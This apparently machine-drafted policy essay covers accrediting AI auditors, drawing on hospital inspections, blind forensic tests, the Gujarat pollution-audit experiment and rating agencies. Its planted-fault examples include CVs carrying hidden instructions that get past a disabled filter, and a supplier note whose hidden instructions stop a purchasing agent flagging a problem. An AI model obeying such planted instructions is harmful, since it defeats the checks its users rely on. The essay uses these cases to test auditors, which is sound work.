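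Of the patients admitted during inspections, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of other patients. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), or about 12 fewer deaths per 10,000 admissions. At major teaching hospitals, the gap was 0.38 points (0.03 to 0.74). The researchers reshuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times, and the actual gap was larger than 99.5% of the gaps from the reshuffled dates.

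Infection rates and most other measures that inspectors care about did not clearly improve. *Under Scrutiny*, Miller's article from Harvard Medical School, reports that the researchers suspect staff were more alert, and that the effect faded soon after the inspectors left.

This is somewhat encouraging for supporters of accreditation, because the inspections seem to have changed how staff treated patients and not only what they wrote down. But it also means the inspectors saw the hospitals performing slightly better than usual, even though the staff had no warning. An AI auditor who knows weeks ahead that an assessor is coming has more time to prepare than the hospital staff did.

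An accreditor could compare watched audits with unwatched ones to see whether auditors work differently when an assessor is present. If a team spends 60 hours testing in a watched audit but averages 35 in similar unwatched ones, the watched audit is weak evidence of how the team usually works.

Unannounced inspections would work differently for AI auditors than for hospitals, since much of an auditor's work happens on computers. The accreditor could give a firm an hour to hand over the test results from a half-finished audit. A firm that writes its records afterwards would have little to show. Clients would have to agree to this access in their contracts, or the firm could refuse because the results are confidential.

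### Repeating finished audits

Auditors may behave better when they know they are being observed. An accreditor can avoid this problem by examining work they finished before they knew anyone would check it. The PCAOB does this for financial auditors by reviewing parts of selected audits. Kalkar and colleagues propose similar checks for AI audits, with each review ending in one of three verdicts: accepted, accepted with corrections, or materially deficient.

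Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*, reports better PCAOB inspection results at the six largest firms. The audits may have improved, but the inspectors may also have become more lenient, or the firms may have learned which parts of an audit inspectors usually choose to examine. It would help to know whether companies also had to correct their published accounts less often, since inspectors don't decide whether those corrections are made.

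The board is now changing how it inspects. Its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, outlined an overhaul in June (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*), and in July the board named 12 people to a new council on modernising inspections (Bramwell, 2026, *Here's Who's Serving on the PCAOB's Inspections Modernization Council*). It has also proposed dropping a 2024 rule that the largest audit firms employ an outside expert to evaluate their quality control systems (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*), which would remove one independent check and leave more to the inspectors. The board's 2027 budget is $350 million (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*), though inspections are only part of its work.

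A second audit team should not see the first team's conclusions. At the Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory in Texas, a second firearms examiner normally sees the first one's notes when checking their work. The laboratory hid the notes in 40 cases. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the two examiners reached different conclusions in eight of those cases, though they settled every disagreement by discussion. Some of those disagreements might not have come up if the second examiner had read the first one's reasoning beforehand.

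Repeating an audit can give a rough estimate of how many faults both teams missed. Suppose the first team finds 12 faults and the second finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15, so it seems to find about two-thirds of all faults. If so, the 12 it found are two-thirds of a total of about 18. The teams found 17 between them, so they both missed about one.

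The calculation assumes that the teams' misses are unrelated. If both teams used the same method and it can't detect five further faults, the total is 23 and the first team found only 52% of them. Neither team's results would show this. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that someone has to know about the faults independently to measure how often auditors miss the same ones. The surest way to have that knowledge is to plant the faults.

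### Hidden tests in a crime laboratory

The Houston laboratory began hiding invented cases among its real ones in 2015. ANAB had already accredited it, and that accreditation requires proficiency tests. But analysts usually know when they are taking one, because the packaging and paperwork look different. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which American laboratories received both declared tests and samples disguised as ordinary work. The laboratories made more false positives and more false negatives on the disguised samples.

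A separate quality division prepares Houston's hidden cases. Its staff buy blood with a known alcohol content, leave their own fingerprints on tools, and enter invented suspects in the police records system. Several police officers let the staff submit requests under the officers' names. By 2018 the laboratory aimed for hidden cases to equal about 5% of each section's completed work.

Keeping the cases hidden was harder than making them. Analysts spotted one because the handwriting on the form was too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff began to write with their other hand. Analysts spotted another because a crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would hold it. An analyst who correctly identifies a hidden case gets a gift card, and one who guesses wrong pays a dollar. This gives analysts a reason to report their suspicions instead of quietly taking extra care.

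By the end of 2018 the analysts had completed 901 cases, including the 40 firearms checks, and the laboratory judged all of them satisfactory. Analysts had recognised 51. Excluding those and the firearms checks leaves 810 hidden cases that nobody reported recognising. If the failure rate had been 0.4%, at least one of the 810 would very probably have failed.

However, the laboratory's definition of "satisfactory" was fairly generous. In one case, an analyst copied only part of a phone's text messages, and in another, two people overlooked a request to check for fingerprints. The laboratory changed its procedures after both cases, so the tests were useful even when nobody failed.

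The results for firearms examiners depend heavily on how "inconclusive" answers are scored. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes 51 hidden test cases completed by June 2021. Examiners never matched items from different guns or ruled out a true match, but they answered "inconclusive" in 225 of the 529 comparisons that had a right answer, or 43%. (The published figure of 40.3% is based on all 558 comparisons, including items that were unfit to compare.) When the items came from different guns, 74% of the answers were inconclusive.

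The laboratory accepts "inconclusive" if the evidence justifies it, and it had deliberately included some poor evidence. Still, someone who read only that the examiners made no errors would overestimate how often they can tell two guns apart. An AI auditor could likewise avoid errors by reporting that it had too little evidence. An accreditor should therefore keep separate counts of the faults an auditor finds, the faults it misses and the questions it leaves open. An auditor is right to leave a question open if the developer withheld the data, but not if the auditor never asked for it.

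The Houston laboratory may also be better than most. Its own staff wrote both papers, and *Science, evidence, law, and justice* reports that the laboratory grew out of a notorious public failure, which gave it unusual reasons to check its work.

In 2018, the laboratory spent about $30,000 on materials for hidden cases, nearly all of it on blood samples, and about $28,000 on declared tests. The main expense is labour. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a hidden-case programme needs at least two full-time staff.

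### Faults to plant in an AI audit

Kalkar and colleagues want AI evaluators to take proficiency tests, hidden in their routine work where feasible. The organisations running the tests would follow ISO/IEC 17043, the standard for proficiency test providers.

The developer of the hiring tool could let the accreditor plant faults in a copy of the tool and its records before the auditor arrives. Using a copy would keep the faults away from real applicants.

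| Planted fault | What the documents show | How a careful auditor could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled evaluation result | Version 4 passed its bias test | The logs behind the result come from version 3 |
| Undisclosed model change | The tested model is still in use | The same applications no longer get the recorded scores |
| Safeguard switched off | A filter blocks instructions that applicants hide in their CVs | A CV with hidden instructions gets through |
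| Bias in one type of job | The tool selects men and women at similar rates overall | Paired applications for warehouse jobs show a gap |

An auditor who only reads the documents would miss all four faults. Similar faults also occur without anyone planting them. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a package of AI safeguards that shipped with a defect: most of its rules failed to load, without any warning. Checking the package's name and version would have been falsely reassuring.

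One paper proposes an experiment in which researchers plant faults in AI agents and have other AI agents audit them. One fault is a supplier's note with hidden instructions that stop a purchasing agent from flagging a problem. Another is a duplicate invoice with a different payee. The experiment would measure how often an auditor built on the same model as the agent misses the same faults. The paper also estimates that a conventional internal audit of an agent finds 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see, but that figure comes from assumed values, not from an experiment.

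The developer's cooperation creates problems that the police's cooperation did not create in Houston. A developer caught making a real undisclosed change could claim that the change was part of the test. To prevent this, the accreditor could deposit a sealed list of the planted faults with a third party before the audit starts. The accreditor should also withhold the results from the developer, which could otherwise learn which faults its auditor tends to miss.

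An accreditor could instead invent a client. This might work for hiring tools, which many small companies make, but anyone who audits frontier developers knows who those developers are and would recognize a fake one. Inventing a client would also be expensive, because the accreditor would have to pay for a whole audit. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even the lightest kind of frontier audit could cost $300,000 or more.

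### How many planted faults are enough

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good auditor finds 85% of planted faults and a weak one finds 60%. If an auditor finds each fault with probability *p*, independently of the others, the binomial formula gives the chance of finding exactly *k* out of *n*:

P(exactly *k* found) = [*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

With five faults and a pass mark of four, the good auditor finds all five with probability 0.85⁵, or 44.4%. There are five ways to miss exactly one, so the chance of finding exactly four is 5 × 0.85⁴ × 0.15, or 39.2%. The good auditor's total chance of passing is therefore about 84%. The same calculation gives the weak auditor a 34% chance.

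The table extends this to longer tests. Its last two columns assume that half of all auditors are weak and that each planted fault costs $5,000.

| Planted faults | Pass mark | Good auditor passes | Weak auditor passes | Share of passing auditors who are weak | Cost per auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 84% | 34% | 29% | $25,000 |
| 20 | 15 | 93% | 13% | 12% | $100,000 |
| 40 | 30 | 97% | 4% | 4% | $200,000 |

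A test with five faults is cheap, but it passes a third of weak auditors and fails one in six good ones. Increasing the number to 20 faults costs another $75,000 and catches more than half of the weak auditors who would have passed the five-fault test. Going from 20 to 40 faults costs more than that and catches fewer additional weak auditors.

Even with 20 faults in the test, about one good auditor in 15 fails, and it would be harsh to end a firm's accreditation over bad luck. If everyone who failed could take one fresh test of the same length, more than 99% of good auditors would pass in the end, but so would 24% of weak ones.

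These figures are somewhat optimistic, because faults in the same audit are not independent. An auditor who gets poor access or assigns a tired team may miss several at once. Statisticians adjust for this with the formula that Ghanem and Al-Bander apply to groups of similar auditors:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between finding one fault and finding another in the same audit. If *ρ* is 0.1, the accreditor learns about as much from 20 faults in a single audit as from seven independent ones. If it spreads the 20 faults over five audits, with four in each, it learns about as much as from 15 independent ones.

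Spreading the planted faults across audits takes time, though. If a firm does 20 audits a year and the accreditor follows Houston's 5% target, the accreditor will plant faults in one audit a year and need five years to reach 20. By then the firm may have different staff and AI systems may have different faults. To finish within Singapore's 12-month accreditation period, the accreditor would have to plant faults in a quarter of the firm's audits.

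An auditor could also find every planted fault by calling everything a fault, so the accreditor has to include parts that it knows are sound. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that ran its own verification tool on 60 clean cases without a false alarm. That is encouraging, but a tool that raises false alarms in 5% of clean cases would still raise none in 60 about one time in 20.

### What planted faults cannot measure

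An accreditor can plant only the faults it has thought of. Suppose a good auditor finds 85% of the familiar kinds but only 20% of the kinds nobody knows how to plant. If a third of real faults are kinds nobody knows how to plant, the auditor finds about 63% of all faults, but its test score would be about 85%. Harms that appear only after months of use are also hard to plant in an audit that lasts a few weeks. Accreditors could add new faults after each serious incident, but the first auditors to face a new kind of fault would still not have been tested on it.

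Leaks could ruin a test quickly. Learning five of the 20 faults in advance would raise the chance that the weak auditor in the example passes from 13% to 40%, and learning ten would raise it to 83%. Leaks are likely if the accreditor reuses its cases, because auditors change jobs and consultants who help firms gain accreditation would pay to know what is on the test. Answers could also spread through AI tools if an auditor gives a test case to a model whose developer later trains on it.

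Some training for the test would be welcome, because an auditor who expects a switched-off safeguard will test the safeguards, as customers want. The training is wasted if the auditor instead learns to recognise the accreditor's habits, as Houston's analysts learned to notice neat handwriting. An accreditor could tell the difference by planting a familiar fault in a new way, which an auditor who has learned to test safeguards should still find but one who has learned the accreditor's habits may miss.

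Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle to repeating audits than to planting faults, because a second team needs access to the same secrets as the first. Kalkar and colleagues suggest background and security checks on evaluators, enforceable confidentiality agreements, and controlled environments that restrict copying. An evaluator that mishandled a developer's information could lose its approval. These measures should answer many reasonable objections, but the developer would also have to keep an exact copy of the system as first audited. Without it, a second team that found a new fault could not tell whether the first team had missed it or the developer had introduced it since.

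## Who chooses, pays and removes the auditor

Planting faults tests whether an auditor can find problems, but a capable auditor may still have reasons not to report them. The best experiment on those reasons took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories had to hire outside auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers worked with the state regulator to change who chose, paid and checked these auditors.

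### An experiment on 473 factories

Gujarat's auditors had something close to accreditation. The regulator certified them every two years, each team needed members with degrees in chemistry, biology and engineering, and a firm could lose its certificate for false reports. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

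In 2009 the researchers randomly put about half of the 473 factories under a new system for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

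The other factories kept the old system. Late in the second year, the colleges took readings at a sample of factories in both groups, which showed what the auditors should have reported.

Under the old system, 59% of the colleges' readings for airborne particles were above the legal limit, compared with 7% of the auditors' readings. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Across all pollutants, the new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

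| All pollutants | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Share of excessive readings that passed | 65% | 14% |

The last row is the probability that something bad passes, which accreditors of AI auditors would most like to know. It can be calculated from the other two rows, assuming auditors passed every reading that was really within the limit.

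Some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly at the factories in the new system, so better auditors don't explain the change.

Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, though a few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of that figure. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, probably because the regulator rarely closed a factory or cut off its power unless it was far above the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed factories' behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on the results.

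The experiment can't show which part of the new system mattered most, because every factory in the system got all the parts. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but there was no group without it for comparison. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If factories still chose their auditors, for example, a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors work despite the repeat readings. An accreditor that copied only the cheapest part might therefore get much less than an 80% improvement.

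The regulator later changed its rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that guidelines issued in 2015 require random assignment, and 3ie's *Improved Gujarat's third-party environmental audit norms* adds that the new scheme includes a set fee and repeat checks.

The result should apply best to work that a second team can repeat, such as a bias test on a hiring tool. Even there, some AI auditors may lack both the skill and the incentive to find faults, whereas Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure pollution.

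### Auditors and rating agencies that depend on their clients

According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the audited company still pays for most outside audits of algorithms, as in Gujarat's old system. They give their highest grade of independence only to an auditor that someone other than the company appoints and pays, and that has an enforceable right of access.

Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, show how client payment can go wrong on a larger scale. The Congressional Research Service (2021) lists payment by securities issuers as one suggested reason ratings were too favourable before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. Duflo and colleagues cite a study comparing the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid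 agency had more business at stake.

In 2006, Congress tried to improve credit ratings through more oversight and competition. By March 2024 there were ten government-recognised rating agencies, but the largest three still earned 91% of the revenue, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). GAO's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2012) identified seven other ways to pay the agencies, but nobody had put any of them into practice.

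### When leniency pays

The earlier calculation of when cutting corners pays treated detection and removal as one step. If they are separate, an auditor who cares only about money will be lenient when:

fee kept by leniency > P(detection) × P(removal once detected) × value of accreditation

In an example with invented figures, a lenient report keeps a client worth $1 million to the auditor. Accreditation is worth $20 million in future profits, and the accreditor removes half of the lenient auditors it detects. Detection therefore costs the auditor $10 million on average, so leniency is profitable if the chance of detection is below 10%. An accreditor that repeated 20% of audits, as in Gujarat, and recognised half of the lenient ones would only just reach 10%.

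| What changes | Fee at stake | Removal once detected | Value of accreditation | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1 million | 50% | $20 million | 10% |
| The client would stay for five years | $5 million | 50% | $20 million | 50% |
| The accreditor rarely removes anyone | $1 million | 5% | $20 million | 100% |
| The auditor has little to lose | $1 million | 50% | $2 million | 100% |

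The third case is a real danger because American accreditors rarely revoked a school's accreditation, and only a few firms may be able to audit the largest AI developers.

Smaller penalties, such as the repeated work and suspensions that Kalkar and colleagues propose, are easier to impose. Suppose every auditor caught being lenient spends $300,000 on repeating the work, 40% also lose $2 million during a suspension, and 10% lose the full $20 million. Being caught then costs an average of $3.1 million, so detection has to exceed about 32% to deter leniency. These penalties deter less than removing half of those caught, but much more than removing 5% and letting the rest carry on.

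An accreditor could also penalise individuals. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that financial audits improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings. Suspending the person who signed a bad AI audit would be less disruptive than closing the firm.

Auditors can have reasons other than money to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their findings to keep access to a developer's future models. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its current assessment, but it needs OpenAI's permission to do the next one.

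### A fund that assigns the auditors

More frequent checks make it riskier for an auditor to be lenient. Leniency also becomes less rewarding if the client doesn't choose the auditor, because the client can no longer offer a future contract in return. In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues proposed taking this choice away from the clients of independent verification organizations (IVOs).

A fund within the body that approves IVOs, but with its own governance, would collect compulsory fees from AI companies and use them to hire the IVOs. For an AI tutor used in schools, the process would work like this:

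1. IVOs approved for both AI and education submit plans that set out what they would test, how, and what evidence they need.
2. A committee rejects plans that are technically weak or insecure, then compares the costs of the rest. It also considers how well each IVO did in earlier quality reviews.
3. The tutor's developer can object that the chosen IVO has a conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but can't pick a different one.
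4. The fund pays as the IVO completes agreed stages of the work. The IVO earns nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the companies nor the original IVO could veto its use. The fund's administrator wouldn't see the findings, so it would have less opportunity to reward agreeable findings.

Compulsory fees matter because voluntary funding can stop. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board still relies on Meta to add more.

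The committee would usually choose an auditor, whereas the Gujarat experiment assigned auditors at random. Choosing makes sense when the work needs rare skills, but it also gives companies a reason to lobby the committee. Where several IVOs are good enough, a random draw would be harder to influence and closer to what the experiment tested.

### The case against a fund

Running a fund and repeating audits both cost money. Duflo and colleagues estimate that Gujarat's reforms cost about $1,300 per factory and, much more tentatively, that they brought benefits of $7,300. AI audits are far more expensive, and repeating a fifth of them in full would add about a fifth to the total bill. Nobody has a comparable estimate of the benefits.

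A fund may also be slow to find the right expert. If choosing an auditor takes two months, a frontier developer may release another model in that time. A new auditor then has to learn how the developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where getting to know a client is costly. The fund could assign each frontier developer an auditor for, say, three years, before anyone knows which models the auditor will examine.

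The fund itself could fall under the companies' influence, because a handful of developers would provide much of its income. Its staff might come to prefer auditors who cause few complaints, and auditors would then have one powerful customer to please instead of several. According to GAO, some people who wrote to the US financial regulator about rating agencies similarly worried that a new payment system could replace one set of conflicts with another. Kalkar and colleagues propose fixed terms for committee members, published rules and a yearly outside audit of the fund. These measures would make favouritism easier to spot, but they wouldn't stop a government from cutting the fund's budget after an unwelcome finding.

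The most serious obstacle in frontier AI is the shortage of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, so a random draw could actually change the auditor. If only two firms can do a job, both know they will get it again soon, whoever makes the choice. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating frontier AI for specialised non-profits and government institutes. Many experts also own shares in the developers.

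Brundage and colleagues didn't recommend a particular way to pay auditors, because there was so little evidence. They wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, but the companies in the White House Accord are due to hire their own auditors by then. A fund is more likely to work for hiring tools, which have more clients, more potential auditors and tests that are easier to repeat.

### Rules that limit the paperwork

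A fund and an oversight body would both ask auditors for documents. Five rules could limit those demands, though the evidence from universities supports some of the rules better than others.

| Rule | University finding behind it | How strong the support is |
|---|---|---|
| Approve auditors for narrow kinds of work | Engineering courses appeared to improve after ABET named 11 skills and dropped detailed curriculum rules | Modest: one reform that changed several things at once |
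| End approval when methods change | American accreditors' applications are two years old when the advisory committee discusses them | Good evidence that files go stale, but none that expiry improves the work |
| Cap the number of documents | Central offices at Argentine universities did more than the accreditation rules required | Modest, and there is little evidence that paperwork reduced teaching |
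| Accept existing working records | Some English universities wrote special plans for a funding council that would have accepted their internal ones | Fairly good evidence of wasted effort, from a few universities |
| Separate advice from the verdict | Scotland's improvement-focused reviews matched student ratings better than English reviews did | Weak: very few institutions, and other differences between the countries |

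An auditor approved only to test hiring tools for bias wouldn't have to document how it handles cybersecurity. But a narrow audit can miss the most important problem. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company may keep a promise "in form but not in substance" if the audit's scope is too narrow. An auditor should therefore be free to report a suspected fault outside its field and ask for a specialist, even if it can't judge the fault itself.

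Expiry creates less paperwork if only the affected part of an approval lapses than if every auditor has to reapply in full each year. Suppose researchers discover that a common bias test misses discrimination against older applicants. Auditors that use the test would have to show that they had replaced it, but wouldn't need to resubmit their conflict-of-interest rules. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse in a similar way, but acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change should make a finding lapse. A fixed end date is therefore still a useful backstop.

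The Argentine finding suggests capping what auditors may submit as well as what an accreditor may demand. Otherwise, nervous applicants will add documents nobody asked for. Because language models write much of the text, the cap may save the accreditor more time than it saves the auditor. The cap would help small firms most if the accreditor also asked them for less. Kalkar and colleagues would accept detailed protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations from a small IVO instead of requiring a compliance department.

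Working records are the most promising replacement for files written specially for the accreditor, because they save effort and can show what the auditor did. In the fund proposal, the auditor's plan serves as its bid, its request for access and the basis for its pay. An accreditor could compare the same plan with the test logs and the final report. The auditor's staff may start to write their logs with the accreditor in mind, so the accreditor should pick finished audits at random and ask for the original files.

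Conflicts of interest are a stronger reason than the Scottish example to separate advice from the verdict. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) warns that auditors who also work as consultants have a serious conflict, and Kalkar and colleagues would ban IVOs from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. An auditor can still explain what is wrong and what evidence would show that the developer had fixed it.

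Accreditors face a similar problem when they help auditors improve, as ANAB did with Schellman, because an assessor who has coached a firm may be reluctant to fail it. An accreditor could have different people coach the firm and decide whether to accredit it, and keep what the firm tells its coach confidential. Auditors would then have less reason to hide their weaknesses, though confidentiality shouldn't cover invented test results.
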